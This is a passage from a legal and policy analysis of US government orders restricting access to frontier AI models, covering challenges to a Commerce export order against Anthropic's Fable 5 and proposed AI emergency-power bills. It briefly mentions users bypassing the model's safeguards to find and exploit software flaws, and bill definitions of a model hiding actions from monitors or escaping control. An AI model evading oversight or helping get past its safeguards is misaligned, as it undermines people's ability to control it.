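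A customer's victory might help only that customer. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that an injunction should generally go no further than the plaintiff needs, so a judge might have barred Commerce only from penalising Anthropic for serving Legion. The APA lets courts cancel an agency's action for everyone, but they may not have that remedy in an ECRA case.

### What the APA exemption takes away

Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a), "the functions exercised under this subchapter" are exempt from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, formal hearings and court review. A judge therefore can't apply the APA's most useful test, whether an agency's decision was arbitrary or lacked evidence. This would have badly weakened a challenge by Anthropic. Its best evidence was that other companies' models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, which tends to show that the order was unreasonable but has little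 bearing on whether Commerce had the power to issue it.

The section has two exceptions. One concerns rules against foreign boycotts. The other gives a company a formal hearing before BIS can fine it for an export violation, but a developer would first have to defy the order and risk a penalty to get that hearing.

A plaintiff could argue that the exemption doesn't apply because prompting a model is not an export, so Commerce was not exercising a function under ECRA when it restricted prompting. A court would probably reject this argument, because any plaintiff who disagreed with Commerce's reading of the statute could avoid the exemption in the same way.

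### The claim that Commerce exceeded its powers

Even without the APA, a court can stop an agency that acts beyond its legal powers (*ultra vires*). The leading case on ECRA is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). Because of forced labour in Xinjiang, Commerce had put a Chinese textile company on the Entity List, which restricts exports to particular foreign parties. The company argued that ECRA's provision on the list covers threats such as weapons and terrorism, but not human rights abuses.

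The company lost, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, who also wrote the September 2026 majority opinion against Anthropic. A plaintiff must show that Congress has not expressly barred this kind of review, that no other procedure exists for reviewing the claim, and that the agency plainly violated a "clear and mandatory" limit in the statute. An ordinary legal error is not enough. The court repeated an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

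A plaintiff has to show that the June order was clearly unlawful, which weakens several of the arguments against it. Harvard Law Review calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain", while Rozenshtein considered it plausible. The order could stand under either view.

The argument that prompting a model isn't an export also rests largely on BIS's regulations and advisory opinions, and the D.C. Circuit doubted that an agency's violation of its own regulations could support an *ultra vires* claim. The developer would therefore have to rely on ECRA's definition of "export", which covers sending an item abroad and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. But the definition begins with "includes", so Commerce can argue that the list is not complete.

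Two other parts of the ruling help the government. The court relied on ECRA's catch-all clause to uphold the listing. That clause lets the Secretary take any other action that is necessary to carry out the statute and not otherwise prohibited by law. The court also refused to draw conclusions from a bill that Congress had not enacted. A developer therefore can't expect much help from the Remote Access Security Act, even though its supporters said BIS lacked power over remote access.

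The developer's best statutory argument is that § 4817 requires a formal identification of the technology, and Commerce has not publicly cited one for frontier models. The section also forbids controls on informational materials, the kind of specific prohibition a court looks for. But Lutnick also cited § 744.22 of the EAR, and a court could uphold the order if either provision supported it.

A developer should also consider using BIS's internal appeal before the 45-day deadline. If it doesn't appeal, the government could argue that the developer ignored another way to have its claim reviewed.

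#### Deference and the major questions doctrine

In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* that judges must interpret statutes for themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. Moloney (2025) examined what this means for the Entity List and for the term "national security" in ECRA. The ruling probably helps a developer only a little, because the Supreme Court was interpreting the APA. The D.C. Circuit's standard for *ultra vires* claims was already more favourable to agencies than the rule *Loper Bright* abolished, and the D.C. Circuit gives the government extra deference on foreign policy and national security.

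Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political importance. A developer could argue that the doctrine applies to cutting off a leading model worldwide, especially since Commerce had never used § 4817 this way before. The government could answer that ECRA is explicitly about exports and new technologies, and that the Supreme Court has rarely applied the doctrine to national security.

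The doctrine is also hard to use under the *ultra vires* standard. It could help a developer show that Congress never clearly gave Commerce the power, but the developer must also show that Congress clearly forbade what Commerce did. The doctrine would be much more useful where the APA applied, or as a defence if the government tried to enforce a penalty.

### Free speech

Section 4821 does not mention constitutional claims, and courts won't assume that Congress meant to bar them. A free speech claim therefore avoids the *ultra vires* standard, but the developer has to identify whose speech the order restricts.

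#### The encryption and 3-D gun cases

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a license to export encryption software or put its source code online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him 2-1. It treated the source code as speech and the license requirement as a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that the scheme lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The opinion isn't binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules.

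In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, the Sixth Circuit ruled for Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that the government has more room to regulate code than ordinary speech, because code also makes computers do things.

The digital rights group EFF, which fought the encryption controls in court, argues that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same concerns. The comparison is closest for a developer that wants to publish weights, because Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code that other programmers could read. It is weaker for Anthropic, which never offered the public a copy of Fable 5.

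Defense Distributed, a company that posted computer files for 3D-printing guns, had less success. The State Department warned the company in May 2013 that it might have exported technical data without permission. The company sued in 2015 and lost its request for a preliminary injunction. The Fifth Circuit upheld the denial in 2016 without deciding whether the files were speech. The court reasoned that a wrongly granted injunction would do permanent damage, because nobody could remove the files from the internet afterwards.

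That reasoning would count heavily against a developer that asked a court to let it publish weights during a lawsuit. It would matter much less for a closed model, because the provider can cut off access again if the government wins.

#### Are weights, code or answers speech?

Scholars disagree most about whether model weights are protected speech. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights are mainly instructions for machines. An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a strong claim to be pure speech, which would subject most restrictions to the strictest constitutional test.

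Rozenshtein's argument is more convincing for raw weights, because nobody can read billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. But publishing weights helps researchers study a model and share what they learn, which is close to what the Sixth Circuit protected in *Junger*.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) takes the middle position that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights, and protects generated text when a person uses the model as a tool. It also classes limits on open release or API access as a prior restraint, which makes sense if the protected speech is the text people produce with a model, not the weights.

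For a closed model, the answers matter more than the weights. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) gives two reasons to protect the answers: Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and developers make expressive choices about training data, goals and guardrails. Barthold bases the second reason on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about what to display as expression.

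Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same decision. It points out that almost every justice doubted whether using AI tools, at least to moderate content, counts as protected speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a chatbot can give an opinion that neither its user nor anyone at the developer holds. Such an opinion is hard to call the developer's speech. But a user may have a right to read it, so Barthold's argument about receiving information is the stronger of his two arguments.

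Even that argument is less useful against an order like the one in June, which did not forbid Americans from using the models. Foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights, so the developer would have to argue that it has a right to communicate with foreign customers, or that the government knew the order would cut off Americans too.

#### The government's reply

The government would argue that it was restricting what a model can do, not the ideas it expresses. It could cite the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *TikTok v. Garland*, which upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed that the law affected speech but deferred to Congress's judgement about national security. But it also relied on Congress's detailed findings, which a letter like Lutnick's lacks.

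Under the intermediate test that the Court used in that case, the government must not restrict much more speech than it needs to. This would be a developer's best argument, because stopping Legion's Canadian engineers from working on legal software does very little to keep a model from Chinese military intelligence. An order limited to suspicious accounts or to cyber requests would be much easier for the government to defend.

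A developer can also challenge the procedure behind an order. Courts expect a system that licenses speech to have clear standards, short deadlines and prompt court review, and the June letter provided none of these. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should have First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

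The First Amendment question will matter most if BIS narrows the EAR's exclusion for published weights or writes to a developer just before it openly releases a model. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

### Due process

The most useful recent precedent is the D.C. Circuit's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). In 2024 the Defense Department put Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, on a list of Chinese military companies without first showing it the evidence. The court held that the Department should have given Hesai the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond before making a final decision.

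Hesai had to show that the listing harmed its reputation and also took away a legal right, here the right to be considered for certain government contracts. It didn't have to name a contract it had lost. The government said advance notice might let companies hide their foreign ties, but the court wanted a specific reason why notifying Hesai would cause a problem. Hesai also didn't have to prove that its response would have changed the outcome.

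A developer that receives a letter could argue that it has lost the right to serve foreign customers without a license, a right its competitors still have. It would also need to show that the government damaged its reputation, and public statements like David Sacks's remark about a "cyber weapon" would help. The government could reply that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, as the Supreme Court held in 1904.

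The developer might therefore do better to argue that its existing contracts are property. In *Ralls* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company should have seen the unclassified evidence before the president ordered it to give up wind farm projects it had already bought.

The government's best answer to a claim that it denied a developer notice and a hearing is that the order was urgent. Officials believed that users could already get past Fable 5's safeguards, and they could argue that the three phone calls before the letter gave Anthropic a hearing. Anthropic could reply that a call is not much of a hearing if officials don't share the evidence. The D.C. Circuit accepted notice and a hearing after the fact in its September ruling on the supply-chain designation, so a court might accept the same for an urgent export order. A developer would then have a better claim about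 the delay in disclosing evidence, if the government still hadn't shared what was unclassified a week or two after the order.

Most customers have a much weaker due process claim. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing when the government withdrew the home's certification, because the government had acted against the home, not the residents. Legion's Canadian developers were in a better position than ordinary American users in one respect, because the order covered them directly, but being outside the United States would have weakened their constitutional claims.

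Winning on due process may not restore access to a model. The D.C. Circuit sent Hesai's case back so that the Department could give the company a proper hearing. The ruling came 27 months after Hesai sued, and by then the Department had already put Hesai on a new list.

### Why a short order may never be reviewed

Federal courts decide only live disputes, so if the government lifts an order before the court rules, the court usually dismisses the case as moot. This happened in *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (D.C. Cir. 2007), an export case. The State Department had a policy of denying the company's applications for licenses to export weapons. While the company's appeal was pending, the Department wrote that it would end the policy and go back to deciding applications case by case.

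The company still wanted a ruling on whether the APA applied to such denials, but the court dismissed the appeal without deciding the question and cancelled the lower court's ruling. After two years of litigation, the company could apply for licenses again, but later exporters had no ruling to rely on.

A plaintiff can ask a court to continue under either of two exceptions:

- **Voluntary cessation.** A defendant can't normally end a case just by stopping the conduct that led to it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court held the government to the same demanding standard as private defendants. It let a man continue his challenge to his place on the No Fly List even though the FBI had removed him, because the FBI had not shown that it wouldn't put him back for the same reasons.
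- **Capable of repetition, yet evading review.** A court can hear a case about a measure that is too short for normal litigation if the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face it again. Eighteen days is easily short enough.

Anthropic would have had a reasonable argument under both. U.S. Ordnance lost partly because it gave the court no reason to expect a repeat, whereas Commerce expressly reserved the right to reimpose controls on Anthropic. The government could answer that the new classifier and Anthropic's commitments had changed the facts, so any future order would be a different dispute. Legion could have made similar arguments, but it would also have had to show that it would still depend on whichever model Commerce restricted next. Legion dropped the case without testing these arguments.

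A case can also survive if the first measure still does harm. In Hesai, the D.C. Circuit found no evidence that the 2024 listing had stopped affecting the company's reputation, and noted that the Department might have repeated its mistake in the new listing.

The older cases show how often an agency's change of policy has prevented a final answer:

| Case | Sued | What the government did | How the case ended |
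|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein: encryption code | 1995 | Relaxed the rules in January 2000 | Dismissal in 2003; the 1999 speech ruling had already been withdrawn |
| Junger: encryption code | 1996 | Relaxed the rules in January 2000 | The Sixth Circuit revived the case and held that code is speech |
| U.S. Ordnance: weapons licenses | 2005 | Ended its policy of denial in 2007 | Moot; no ruling on the APA |
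| Defense Distributed: 3-D gun files | 2015 and 2018 | Settled the first suit, then moved control of the files to Commerce | Claims for an injunction moot in 2023 |
| Legion LegalTech: Fable 5 | June 2026 | Withdrew the order a week after Legion sued | Legion dropped the suit |

A claim for money doesn't become moot when an order ends, but the government is immune from most claims for damages. A developer could sue in the Court of Federal Claims, arguing that the order took its property without compensation. Courts have usually rejected such claims when they arose from sanctions or trade restrictions.

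### Suing or negotiating

Negotiation was faster than litigation in June. Anthropic got Mythos 5 back for selected organisations in 14 days, and Commerce withdrew the whole order after 18. Even a quick injunction would have come later, and Judge Lin had delayed her March injunction by seven days to let the government appeal. Legion sued three days before the partial relief, but Anthropic had already been in talks for almost two weeks, and nothing suggests that the suit made a difference.

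A developer can negotiate and sue at the same time. Anthropic negotiated with Commerce while it was suing the Defense Department, and a developer can prepare a complaint and witness statements in the first week without filing them. Suing makes most sense when officials won't say what would end the order, or when the developer has nothing they want. For example, if the order is tied to trade talks with China, the developer can't resolve it by building a new classifier.

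Secret evidence can make a case hard to win. A judge may read classified material without showing it to the company, which has a right to respond only to the unclassified part. But a lawsuit can also force the government to explain its decision. Anthropic's victory in California depended heavily on an internal memorandum that the government had to produce. In an ECRA case, the government would probably argue that it doesn't have to produce a similar record because the APA doesn't apply. A developer therefore has a better chance of getting documents through a constitutional claim.

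A developer may also worry that officials will retaliate by delaying its licenses, refusing to clear its trusted partners or writing another letter. Punishing a company for suing or for criticising the government violates the First Amendment, whether or not its model's answers are speech. According to Lawfare, Anthropic made a retaliation claim against the Defense Department, asserting its right to express views on AI safety. But such a claim requires proof of motive, and no published document confirms the suspicion that Commerce targeted Anthropic because of that earlier dispute. A customer or trade association can sue instead, which gives officials less reason to blame the developer.

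A ruling would affect every developer. If Anthropic had won, its competitors would have benefited without paying for the case or risking their relations with the government. If it had lost, a court would have approved a power that BIS had previously only asserted. A purely statutory challenge in Washington would probably lose under the D.C. Circuit's standard, so a developer that wants a useful precedent should include constitutional claims and consider suing in its home district. It should also wait, if it can, for an order that is easier to challenge, such as one that cuts off customers with no plausible link to the stated danger.

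A developer that settles should limit its release of claims to the order in dispute, keep the right to challenge a new one, and ask the court to retain the power to enforce the settlement. In 2018 Defense Distributed gave up all claims it had or might later discover, in return for approval to publish its files. The parties did not ask the judge to supervise the settlement. When the company sued again, the government argued that the release barred most of its claims and that no court could order the State Department to comply with the settlement, according to the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2023).

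## Laws proposed to replace orders by letter

Under current export law, the Commerce Department can restrict a model by letter without explaining its evidence, setting an end date or defending the decision under the usual standard of court review. Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would create powers specifically for AI models. Both date from 23 July 2026, and each has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor.

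Neither bill had become law by early December. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as in committee. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had wanted a committee vote that month (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before the midterm elections (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

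Senate leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are also negotiating the text of a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to a Reuters report described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could restrict a model | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | The federal government; its exact powers are under discussion |
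| Developers covered | Any that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those earning at least $500 million a year from systems that cost over $100 million in computing to develop | Those with the most advanced models |
| Finding needed | Imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" has occurred | The model is unsafe |
| Duration | Up to 45 days provisionally, then 90 days, renewable | No limit | Not published |
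| Notice | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent | None required | Not published |
| Appeal | Hearing decided within 30 days; court review of final orders only | Petition within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days | Federal court |
| Top civil penalty for disobeying | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day | Not published |
| Status | In House committees when Congress last acted on it | Introduced in the House | No text published by mid-September |

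### How the FRONTIER Act would limit the Commerce Secretary

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. Cyber weapons count, so a bypass like the one reported in June could qualify if it were serious enough.

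The Secretary could act first on a "preliminary determination" and make the full written finding later. Even a provisional order would have to include information that Anthropic did not receive in June: the acts or circumstances behind the risk, what would end the order, and, if the developer could fix the problem, a description of the fix.

Instead of shutting a model down, the Secretary could also restrict particular users, purposes or channels of access, or suspend the model only until it has a specified safeguard. An order would normally cover retrained versions of the model and new models trained largely on its answers, so a developer couldn't avoid it by releasing a slightly modified copy.

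One gap in the bill that matters to a developer is its limit on court review. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on a claim that the section itself or the Secretary's authority under the Act was unconstitutional. An 18-day order like the June one could therefore begin and end without a judge examining the evidence. The Secretary could even let a provisional order run for its full 45 days and never issue a final order.

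The other gap is in the clause that would bar any official, including the president, from using other powers to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter cited a military intelligence risk, so Commerce could argue that the clause doesn't cover another letter on that ground. A developer could reply that the clause also covers actions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, and cite officials' public statements as evidence of their real reason.

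### What the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The AI Kill Switch Act mainly covers models that act against their developers' or operators' intentions. Covered incidents include a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system, a loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The Act excludes incidents during structured testing.

Large developers would also have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users and shut the model down. A supporter quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues that no current law guarantees companies can do these things.

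The bill gives developers fewer protections than the FRONTIER Act does once an order is in force. The order has no expiry date, and the Homeland Security Secretary doesn't have to say what would end it. The action ordered must be "proportionate" to the incident, so a developer could argue in court that it isn't. The bill also doesn't change Commerce's existing powers, so a developer could receive an order from Homeland Security and an export letter from Commerce.

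### One bypass report under each bill

Suppose a large developer launches a closed model on 1 March, in a year when the bills are fully in force. On 4 March a major customer tells the developer and the White House that its researchers have bypassed the model's safeguards. The model found several minor software flaws that were already known and wrote code to exploit one.

#### Under the FRONTIER Act

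The developer wouldn't have to report the bypass as a critical safety incident, because that term covers events such as stolen weights, loss of control and actual catastrophic harm. If the developer later had reason to believe one of these events had happened, it would have 72 hours to report the event.

A very large developer would also have a licensed independent verifier, a private organisation that assesses how well the developer controls catastrophic risks. If the verifier decided that the bypass invalidated its last assessment, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the developer and the government. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

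Suppose the Secretary decides there is no time for notice and serves a provisional order on 5 March. The developer would then face these dates:

- **5 March:** The order takes effect. The developer restricts the model on the timetable in the order and tells the cloud platforms that resell it.
- **6 March:** The developer applies for a hearing. It could wait until 15 March, but applying early could end the provisional order sooner.
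- **10 March:** The developer finishes a new filter and applies to have the order lifted. The Secretary has 14 days to answer.
- **24 March:** The answer on the new filter is due, 19 days after the order.
- **5 April:** The Secretary's decision after the hearing is due.
- **12 April:** The provisional order ends, if the Secretary took until 5 April to decide and has not issued a final order.

If the Secretary issued a final order on 12 April, it could last until 11 July without renewal. The developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days of the filing. The judge could consider whether the order was arbitrary, which a judge can't do for an export letter.

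At the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it, which would be hard on these facts. The bill excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible from a source other than an AI model, and this should cover the known flaws. Evidence that competing models can do the same thing doesn't fit that exclusion, but the developer could still argue that help anyone can get from a competitor's model is "publicly available".

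The Secretary might instead give notice before acting. The bill sets no minimum time for fixing the problem, so officials could argue that a 90-minute deadline, like the one they reportedly gave Anthropic, was enough.

#### Under the AI Kill Switch Act

The researchers' report alone probably wouldn't justify an order. If they were testing the model in a controlled environment, the exemption for structured testing should apply. A model that a user tricks into helping also isn't obviously pursuing its own goal.

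The answer could change if a criminal used the bypass to attack a hospital. The government might then argue that the model had acted against its developer's instructions in a high-stakes setting. If it issued an order on 5 March, the developer would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and usage records, notify users where it could and confirm the shutdown. The developer would have until 7 March to ask for reconsideration. If it filed that day, the department would have until 12 March to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The developer would have until 4 May to go to the D.C. Circuit, but the model would stay restricted unless the court or the department acted.

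The developer would also have to report the incident within 15 days of learning of it. It should count the 15 days from when its staff first see evidence of the attack, even if they are still arguing about whether the incident is covered.

#### Under the Senate draft

The draft as reported would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and they would need records showing how they had done so. It is unclear whether a power to block a "release" would let the government withdraw a model three days after launch. This is the first point for developers to check when the senators publish a text.

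### Should officials keep acting case by case?

Supporters of the current system, including Scott Kupor of the White House task force, argue that AI changes faster than Congress can legislate. In June, officials restricted Fable 5 a day after receiving Amazon's report. A detailed rule might not have covered the bypass Amazon reported, and a company can comply with a rule without making its model safer.

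Developers can't prepare for a standard that doesn't exist. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote in June that nobody, including the administration, knew which safety practices would have made officials comfortable with a broad release. Defenders of the current system can argue that officials need experience before they can write a good standard. That is a reasonable defence of acting without a detailed rule, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence or leaving an order open-ended. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary act as fast as Lutnick did.

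#### A blocking power with limits

When Anthropic asked for a statutory process in June, it accepted in principle a government power to block models. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also saying that the industry must slow down. The Center for American Progress would give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. It concedes that the June action may have been legitimate, but wants these limits to apply whichever legal authority officials use, which would close the gap left by the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause.

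Critics can object that officials who hesitate to stretch export law might routinely use a power that a statute expressly gave them, and that court review could come too late to save a launch. Supporters can answer that Commerce already claims the power and has used it with none of these limits. That answer is convincing only if Congress also restricts the older powers, because officials could otherwise choose whichever power had the weakest safeguards.

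A congressional override would be harder to use than it sounds, because the president could veto it. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by a vote of one or both houses alone, so it would have to pass a law.

#### Rules for companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company develops, secures and uses its models internally, and that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger. A law could instead cover companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research.

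However, good company procedures won't take a dangerous model offline. Supporters of this approach can reply that better procedures would make emergencies rarer, and that Congress could keep a narrow emergency power for those that still occur. The FRONTIER Act already combines procedural duties with emergency powers. Its audit and reporting duties increase with a company's revenue and AI spending, while its emergency orders apply to particular models.

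People who favour company rules disagree about who should check compliance. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers. ARI, an advocacy group, argues that the government should do the checking until a private market develops, and that it must always be able to act if private checks fail.

#### No licensing at all

Opponents of licensing fear that it would slow American developers and favour companies large enough to handle the paperwork. A Chinese competitor could release a similar model while an American company waited for permission. Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", Solender reported.

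Officials cleared customers for GPT-5.6 even without a licensing law. A consistent opponent of licensing could argue that Congress should take away the powers that made this possible, such as the power to restrict remote access to models by letter. Doing so would protect developers better than a promise not to license, but it would leave the government with fewer options in an emergency.

Neither House bill requires approval of each model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would need a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, but would not have to pass a test. Another option is mandatory testing without a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal under which developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The paper warns that the requirement would be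 effective only if CAISI had enough staff to keep up.

### What to prepare before Congress decides

The access controls, fallback model and dated safeguard tests that prepare a developer for an export letter would also help under any of these bills. The two House bills make three more preparations worthwhile:

- a record of whether each harmful answer found in testing is also available from ordinary public sources;
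- a lawyer and an engineer who can draft a petition within 48 hours and prepare for a hearing within 10 days;
- one incident log that records when staff first learned of a problem, so that lawyers can apply several reporting deadlines to the same facts.

Neither House bill delays its emergency power, so a developer would need these from the day the bill became law. Other work can wait, because the FRONTIER Act would give large developers at least a year to publish a compliant safety framework and arrange their first audit. Hiring a verifier would take longer, because the government would first have to license one. A developer can look for possible auditors now, but signing a long contract would be risky because Congress may change the requirements.

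Developers should continue working on state compliance in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act is meant to pre-empt the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), but its pre-emption clause is one of the provisions most likely to change. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier and broader draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its pre-emption of state laws made it harmful overall.

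Even if no bill passes, Congress may demand documents. After Democrats' victories in the November midterms, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised AI companies to review their past dealings with the government and their document-retention rules before the new Congress begins. It also advised them to check that any voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. For example, a developer that promised Commerce monthly safeguard tests should have the results ready before a committee asks for them.
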